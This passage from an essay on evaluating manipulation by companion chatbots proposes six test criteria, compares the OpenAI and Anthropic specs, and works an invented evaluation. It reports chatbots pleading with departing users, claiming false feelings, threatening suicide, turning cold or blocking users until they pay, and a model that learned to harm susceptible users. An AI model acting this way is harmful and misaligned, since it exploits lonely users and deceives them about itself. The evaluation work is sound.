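| Slot machine calculations and lab tests | How often a machine celebrates a loss, and what players think they won | The same game with different sounds | The heaviest gamblers |
| Crawls of shopping sites | How many sites use a known dark pattern | None | Whether the pattern works |
| Sign-up experiments | How many more people accept an offer | The same offer with plain buttons | Whether they are glad later |
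| Company documents | What managers knew and chose | Usually none | What users wanted |
| Farewell audit | How often apps answer a goodbye with pressure | None | Long-standing users |
| Farewell experiments | Extra time and messages after a goodbye | A neutral goodbye | People with their own reason to leave |
| App walk-throughs and interviews | Designs on each screen, and how users experience them | None | How common the experiences are |
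| Benchmarks | How often a model gives a suspect reply | Other models | Effects on people |
| Persuasion experiments | Changes in belief and behaviour | Information cards, or a chatbot with other instructions | Attachment to a companion |
| Trials over several weeks | Loneliness, dependence and wellbeing | Another chatbot or activity | Rare harms and very heavy use |

No study in the table randomly assigned long-standing users of a companion app to receive either its usual goodbyes or neutral ones. That experiment would fill the biggest gap, but only the companies can easily run it. Other evaluators can still make substantial progress with six criteria drawn from this research.

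### Does it press harder when someone wants to leave?

A user who says goodbye has explicitly indicated that they want to end the conversation. Britain's Gambling Commission already forbids products from encouraging customers to continue after they have indicated they want to stop, and Virginia's technology commission has proposed a "friction-free exit" for chatbots.

The evaluator counts the goodbyes needed to end a chat and checks whether the chatbot presses the user more after a goodbye than before it. The control is a copy of the same conversation in which the user makes an ordinary remark instead of saying goodbye. If an app asks a question after 60% of ordinary remarks and 62% of goodbyes, it is probably just talkative. If the figures are 10% and 62%, it is responding to the goodbye.

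Testing how a chatbot responds to goodbyes misses the users who close the app without saying goodbye, which is most people. A company could also pass the test by training its chatbot to respond well to goodbyes, then sending a notification ten minutes later. Evaluators should therefore leave the test account idle for a day and count the messages it receives.

### Does it make false claims about itself or what the user will miss?

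Noggle describes manipulation as inducing a mistake. When a chatbot says "I've been waiting for you all day", the mistake is a false belief about the system, which an evaluator can check. Raters list what each reply states or implies about the system, then compare the list with how the app works. To measure the effect of claiming a need, evaluators compare "Please don't leave, I need you!" with a control message that asks the user to stay without claiming one.

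Claims about feelings are harder to check, because nobody can currently settle whether a language model feels anything, so "unsupported" is a safer label for them than "false". *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by an OpenAI employee, proposes avoiding the problem by making ChatGPT's default personality warm without implying an inner life. It argues that implying one, for example by seeming to fear death, would invite unhealthy dependence.

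The test can mistake fiction for manipulation. The woman whose companion claimed to have eaten at a restaurant knew it hadn't, and the story made her feel less lonely. Evaluators therefore need to ask users what they believed. The test can also miss manipulation, since a statement such as "you'll lose your 200-day streak" may be true and still be intended to make someone anxious.

### Is its warmth conditional on staying or paying?

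One woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and she paid for the messages she needed to win him back. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists ending the interaction when people don't comply as one of the threats an AI system might use. According to De Freitas, conditional warmth is also worrying because unreliable support leaves people anxious and looking for reassurance.

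An evaluator could use pairs of identical accounts to test whether a chatbot becomes colder when a user declines to pay. In each pair, one user agrees to renew a subscription and the other declines, and raters who don't know which is which score the warmth of the chatbot's next 20 replies. A character may sound a little flat after any refusal, so the control is a second set of pairs in which the user accepts or declines something that earns the company nothing, such as watching a film together. If warmth were 12 points out of 100 lower after a refused subscription than after an accepted one, and 4 points lower after a refused film, the 8-point difference would be the penalty for not paying.

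Both accounts need to be on the same plan throughout. Otherwise, subscribers may get a better model that writes warmer replies, and the difference would look like a punishment for everyone else. An app that gushes at everybody, whatever they do, will still pass the test.

### Are people glad later that they stayed?

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer proposed testing whether a design brings people closer to what they actually want. Kirk and colleagues found that some people came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, so the time people spend with a companion can't show whether it passes this test.

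The evaluator asks users beforehand how long they mean to chat, randomly gives them either the suspect reply or a friendly goodbye, and asks the next day whether they are glad the chat ended when it did. The evaluator has to ask everyone in both groups, including those who left at once. A survey of only the people who stayed would miss those who left because the reply annoyed them.

People can be glad about things that are bad for them. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated a flattering chatbot more highly even though it made them less willing to repair a relationship. The survey should therefore also ask about facts such as when users went to sleep and whether they saw their friends. Regret is an imperfect sign too, since someone may regret an honest conversation about their drinking because it was unpleasant.

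### Does the effect survive an explanation?

This criterion follows from Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation is hidden. Smith and colleagues tested warnings and found that they did weaken a chatbot's influence.

This test needs four groups: the suspect reply and the neutral reply, each with and without an explanation. Explaining the neutral reply as well shows how much of any drop is general distrust. Suppose the suspect reply keeps people for 80 seconds longer than the neutral one without an explanation and 20 seconds longer with it. A quarter of the effect has survived:

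20 / 80 = 25%

This is the weakest of the six criteria. A guilt trip can still work after it has been fully explained, as Janice's cancelled holiday shows, and people who recognise a controlling message may get angry and write more. Innocent replies can also fail, since a joke is rarely as funny once someone has explained it. A big drop in effect suggests that the reply depended on users not knowing what it was for, but no drop shows very little.

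### Does the harm fall on a susceptible few?

Averages hide effects that are concentrated in some users. Problem gamblers supplied an estimated 40% of spending on Australian gambling machines, and Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it.

The evaluator repeats the other tests in groups chosen in advance, such as the heaviest users, the loneliest users, and people who have tried to cut down. Each group's results are compared with results for the neutral reply in the same group, because lonely people may stay longer whatever the chatbot says.

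The easiest way to misapply this criterion is to choose the groups after seeing the results. If an evaluator tests 20 groups and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰, treating the groups as independent). The criterion is also better evidence of how serious a problem is than of whether it is manipulation, because a product can seriously harm a few people without manipulating anyone, as peanuts do to people with allergies.

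### Combining the criteria

Each of these tests misses some forms of manipulation. A companion chatbot can accept every goodbye politely and still turn a user against their friends. Tests based on users' reactions would miss the curiosity hook, which annoyed hardly anyone, and flattery, which gets excellent reviews.

Adding up the results to give a score out of six would make this worse. Good marks on other criteria shouldn't offset a companion's threat to kill itself if the user leaves.

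It seems better to judge a reply by two separate criteria, what it says and how it affects users. The transcript alone is enough to object if the chatbot presses someone who has said goodbye, makes unsupported claims about itself that the user hasn't asked for as fiction, or turns cold when the user won't stay or pay. The company should then change the reply, even if it has never kept anyone in a chat. A reply that looks harmless is still a problem if it keeps people talking longer than a neutral control does and they later regret staying, either on average or in a group at particular risk. Warmth that is not objectionable by either criterion is rapport, however much people enjoy it and however often they come back.

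The explanation test then helps to choose a remedy. If the effect disappears once people understand it, a notice may be enough. The results by group show how urgent the remedy is.

More tests produce more false alarms. If a harmless app had an independent 5% chance of failing each of six tests, it would have a 26% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95⁶). Any failure therefore needs confirming on a fresh sample of replies.

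### How published standards compare

The section "Respect real-world ties" in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) bars the chatbot from any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and from initiating undue familiarity or flirtation. These are root-level rules, which neither users nor companies building on the model can override. If a user feels lonely, the model should offer to talk and ask what would help, but it shouldn't say that "talking to you makes me so happy".

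That example fits the criterion on unsupported claims well. Another part of the document forbids the model from pursuing revenue, and recommends telling a user who is short of money and curious about upgrading that the free plan may be enough. But none of the four examples under "Respect real-world ties" involves a user trying to end the chat, a situation companion apps handled very badly.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is the right distinction, but nobody can check it without a measure of benefit, such as a next-day survey with a control group. OpenAI also points out that the Spec covers the model rather than the whole product, so an app built on the model could comply with the Spec and still send 30 notifications a day.

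OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that a model may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat its own prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision. Evaluators should likewise ask users whether they are glad they stayed up talking, rather than rely on a model judge's guess.

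Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Tests with obvious answers have a similar problem. Nearly any model will refuse to tell a user to abandon their friends, but far fewer may be able to say goodbye warmly and let the conversation end.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on rules. It allows reliance that people would endorse on reflection, and says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone is. This is close to asking whether people are glad later. The constitution also says that using judgement means losing some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Evaluation is harder because a single transcript rarely shows what someone would endorse. For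 goodbyes, a firm rule against pleading with someone who wants to go seems better, because there is hardly ever a good reason to do it outside emergencies.

A published standard also isn't evidence of how a model behaves. Anthropic says Claude's replies might not always live up to the constitution. When OpenAI tested its models against all the text-based parts of the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Those scores cover everything from copyright to politeness, so they can't show how often a model encourages someone to depend on it.

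El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, start from the psychological mechanisms that a reply uses. They call a reply manipulative if it is likely to influence someone by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. A failed guilt trip can meet this definition, since the reply only has to be *likely* to have these effects. They then rank the mechanisms by risk of harm:

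- higher: deception, and manipulative strategies such as guilt, fear and threats
- intermediate: anthropomorphism, trust and rapport, and changes to how choices are presented
- lower: personalisation

They say that this ordering "is not an exact science" and invite others to contest it. Two of the placings look doubtful for companion apps. One is rapport, which they rank as intermediate partly because they think AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so seeking rapport always risks deceiving people. But "Good luck tomorrow, I hope the exam goes well" hardly misleads anyone about what they are talking to. Treating such messages as a moderate risk could push companies to make their chatbots colder.

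El-Sayed and colleagues seem to give personalisation too little weight. They reason that tailoring a message doesn't by itself impair anyone's judgement, though they acknowledge that it can make other tactics more effective, for instance by frightening someone prone to anxiety. But Williams and colleagues trained a model that came to harm only susceptible users, and it did so through tailoring. A chatbot that remembers a year of a user's confidences has far more information for tailoring its messages.

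### Four hard cases

There is nothing objectionable about a friend who asks a departing guest "Leaving already?" once, will probably miss them, and fetches their coat. A chatbot that uses the same words does slightly worse, even if it accepts the next goodbye, because it implies a disappointment that nobody has good reason to think it feels. One such reply is a very small fault, but it is no longer small if the app replies this way on most evenings. An evaluator who looked at a single transcript would miss this repetition.

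A chatbot is right to press a suicidal user as hard as it can to keep talking until help arrives, even when the user wants to leave. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Noggle's view that other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong of manipulation, but this case may not involve manipulation at all. "Please stay with me until the ambulance gets there" can be an honest request made for an excellent reason, and most people would probably be grateful for it later.

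OpenAI's October 2025 Spec says that in mental health discussions the model should never quit the conversation and should provide crisis resources when appropriate. Anthropic wants Claude to respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI. Honesty still matters here because hearing "I'll die too if you go" from a chatbot gives the user one more thing to feel guilty about.

Evaluators should score emergencies separately and expect the chatbot to try to keep the user talking after a goodbye. This exception needs limits, or a company could have its chatbot answer every goodbye with "Are you sure you're okay to go?" and claim it was checking on the user's welfare. The exception should apply only if the transcript contains a sign of danger and the chatbot directs the user to human help, then steps back once that help arrives.

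When a user asks for a clingy character, the jealousy is fiction that the user requested, so "I can't live without you" doesn't count as an unsupported claim. An evaluator could test what happens when the user steps out of the story by sending "I really do have to sleep now, this isn't part of the game." If the character still pressures the user to stay, the original request doesn't excuse it.

Evaluators should also check whether the user knew what the character was like before choosing it. The woman whose companion threatened suicide didn't, so choosing it didn't mean she had agreed to be frightened.

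**A language tutor rewards daily streaks.** People often want this kind of pressure, and many learners would admit that they need it. El-Sayed and colleagues mention the demand for persuasive coaching in education and skill development. The tutor doesn't claim to have feelings, and learners can see exactly how the streak works.

A tutor can set a vocabulary test, so it is easier to measure whether the extra use benefits learners than it is for users of a companion app. The company could hide the streak from a random half of learners. If learners who see the streak study for 12 minutes a day and the others for 9, but both groups know the same number of words after three months, the extra time has done little except keep the streak going. Charging learners to restore a broken streak would deserve a closer look, as would showing them a cartoon mascot that cries when they miss a day.

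### A worked evaluation

The app and figures in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to know whether a companion app manipulates people who say goodbye, and the company has agreed to cooperate.

The evaluator starts with 600 test conversations on accounts with a month of daily chats. The company copies each conversation just before the user's last message. In one copy the user says goodbye, and in the other they mention the weather. This gives 600 pairs of replies, with the same history within each pair.

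Two raters, working separately, mark whether each reply presses the user to continue. Among the replies to goodbyes, they both mark 135 and both leave 429 unmarked. The first rater alone marks another 15, and the second alone marks another 21. They agree on 94% of the replies. Since they mark 25% and 26% of replies respectively, chance alone would produce 62% agreement, so

κ = (0.94 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.84

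This is high enough to continue. After discussing their disagreements, they agree that 150 replies to goodbyes (25%) and 30 replies to remarks about the weather (5%) contain pressure. The app therefore applies pressure about 20 percentage points more often when someone is leaving. Of the 150 replies, 90 also contain an unsupported claim, usually that the companion will be lonely.

The evaluator next runs an experiment with 4,000 consenting adult users. For four weeks, a random half get the app's usual replies to goodbyes, and the other half get a friendly farewell that lets them go. The morning after a chat, the evaluator surveys users on whether that chat went on longer than they wanted. The evaluator has decided in advance to report results separately for the heaviest 5% of users, based on the previous month's records.

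| Users | Minutes after first goodbye, usual reply | Minutes, friendly farewell | "Longer than I wanted", usual reply | "Longer than I wanted", friendly farewell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest 5% (100 per group) | 21 | 4 | 45% | 20% |
| Everyone else (1,900 per group) | 3 | 2 | 11% | 10% |
| All users | 3.9 | 2.1 | 12.7% | 10.5% |

Based on the bottom row alone, the company could reasonably say that its replies take less than two minutes of people's time and bother about one extra person in 45. Even that exaggerates the effect on most users. Their replies differ by one percentage point, with a margin of error of about two points, so the tactic may not bother them at all.

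The heaviest users stay 17 minutes longer, and an extra 25% of them say that the chat went on too long. With only 100 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 to 38 points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. These users are a twentieth of the sample and account for 47% of the extra time:

(100 × 17) / (100 × 17 + 1,900 × 1) ≈ 47%

The table assumes that everyone answered the survey, which never happens. If 30 of the 100 heavy users with the usual replies had ignored it, and 32 of the other 70 had said the chat went on too long, the true share of the group who thought so could be between 32% and 62%. The evaluator would need to follow up with the people who didn't answer or check whether their chats differed from those of the people who did.

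Based on these results, the company should change its goodbyes for everybody. The transcripts already justify the change, and the survey shows that the heaviest users would benefit most. The company could also ask users whether their companion has become colder. If 12% of people with the friendly farewell said yes, compared with 9% of the rest, the company could try a warmer farewell before concluding that users like being pleaded with.

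### Why most alarms can be false

The company might then want software to search all its conversations for manipulative replies. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using manipulation classifiers to filter a model's output and to train the model. But even a good classifier makes many mistakes when manipulative replies are rare.

Suppose 1% of replies are manipulative. The detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of harmless replies (its specificity). Out of 10,000 replies, 100 are manipulative and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless replies, which is 495. The share of alarms that are right is

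90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The detector's overall accuracy is still about 95%, which is the figure a company would be more likely to advertise.

The best way to make alarms more reliable is to look where manipulation is common. If 25% of replies to goodbyes are manipulative, as in the invented app, about 86% of the same detector's alarms there are correct. Human review also helps. If raters as accurate as the detector reviewed the 585 flagged replies, they would confirm 81 manipulative ones and wrongly confirm about 25 others, so 77% of the confirmed cases would be real. This assumes that the raters and the software make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake affection for manipulation, the review will remove far fewer false alarms. El-Sayed and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which raters miss a tactic or even score it favourably because it works on them.

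Anyone estimating how common manipulation is has to correct for the false alarms, because the detector flags 5.85% of replies when only 1% are manipulative. The correction uses the detector's known error rates:

(0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

It gives the right answer here, but it is sensitive to small errors in the detector's measured specificity. If the true specificity were 95% and the evaluator measured it as 94.5%, the estimate would fall from 1% to about 0.4%, less than half the true rate.

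Such a detector would work better for choosing replies for people to review than as an automatic filter. A filter would block five or six harmless replies for every manipulative one, and many of the harmless replies would probably be affectionate ones that users value.
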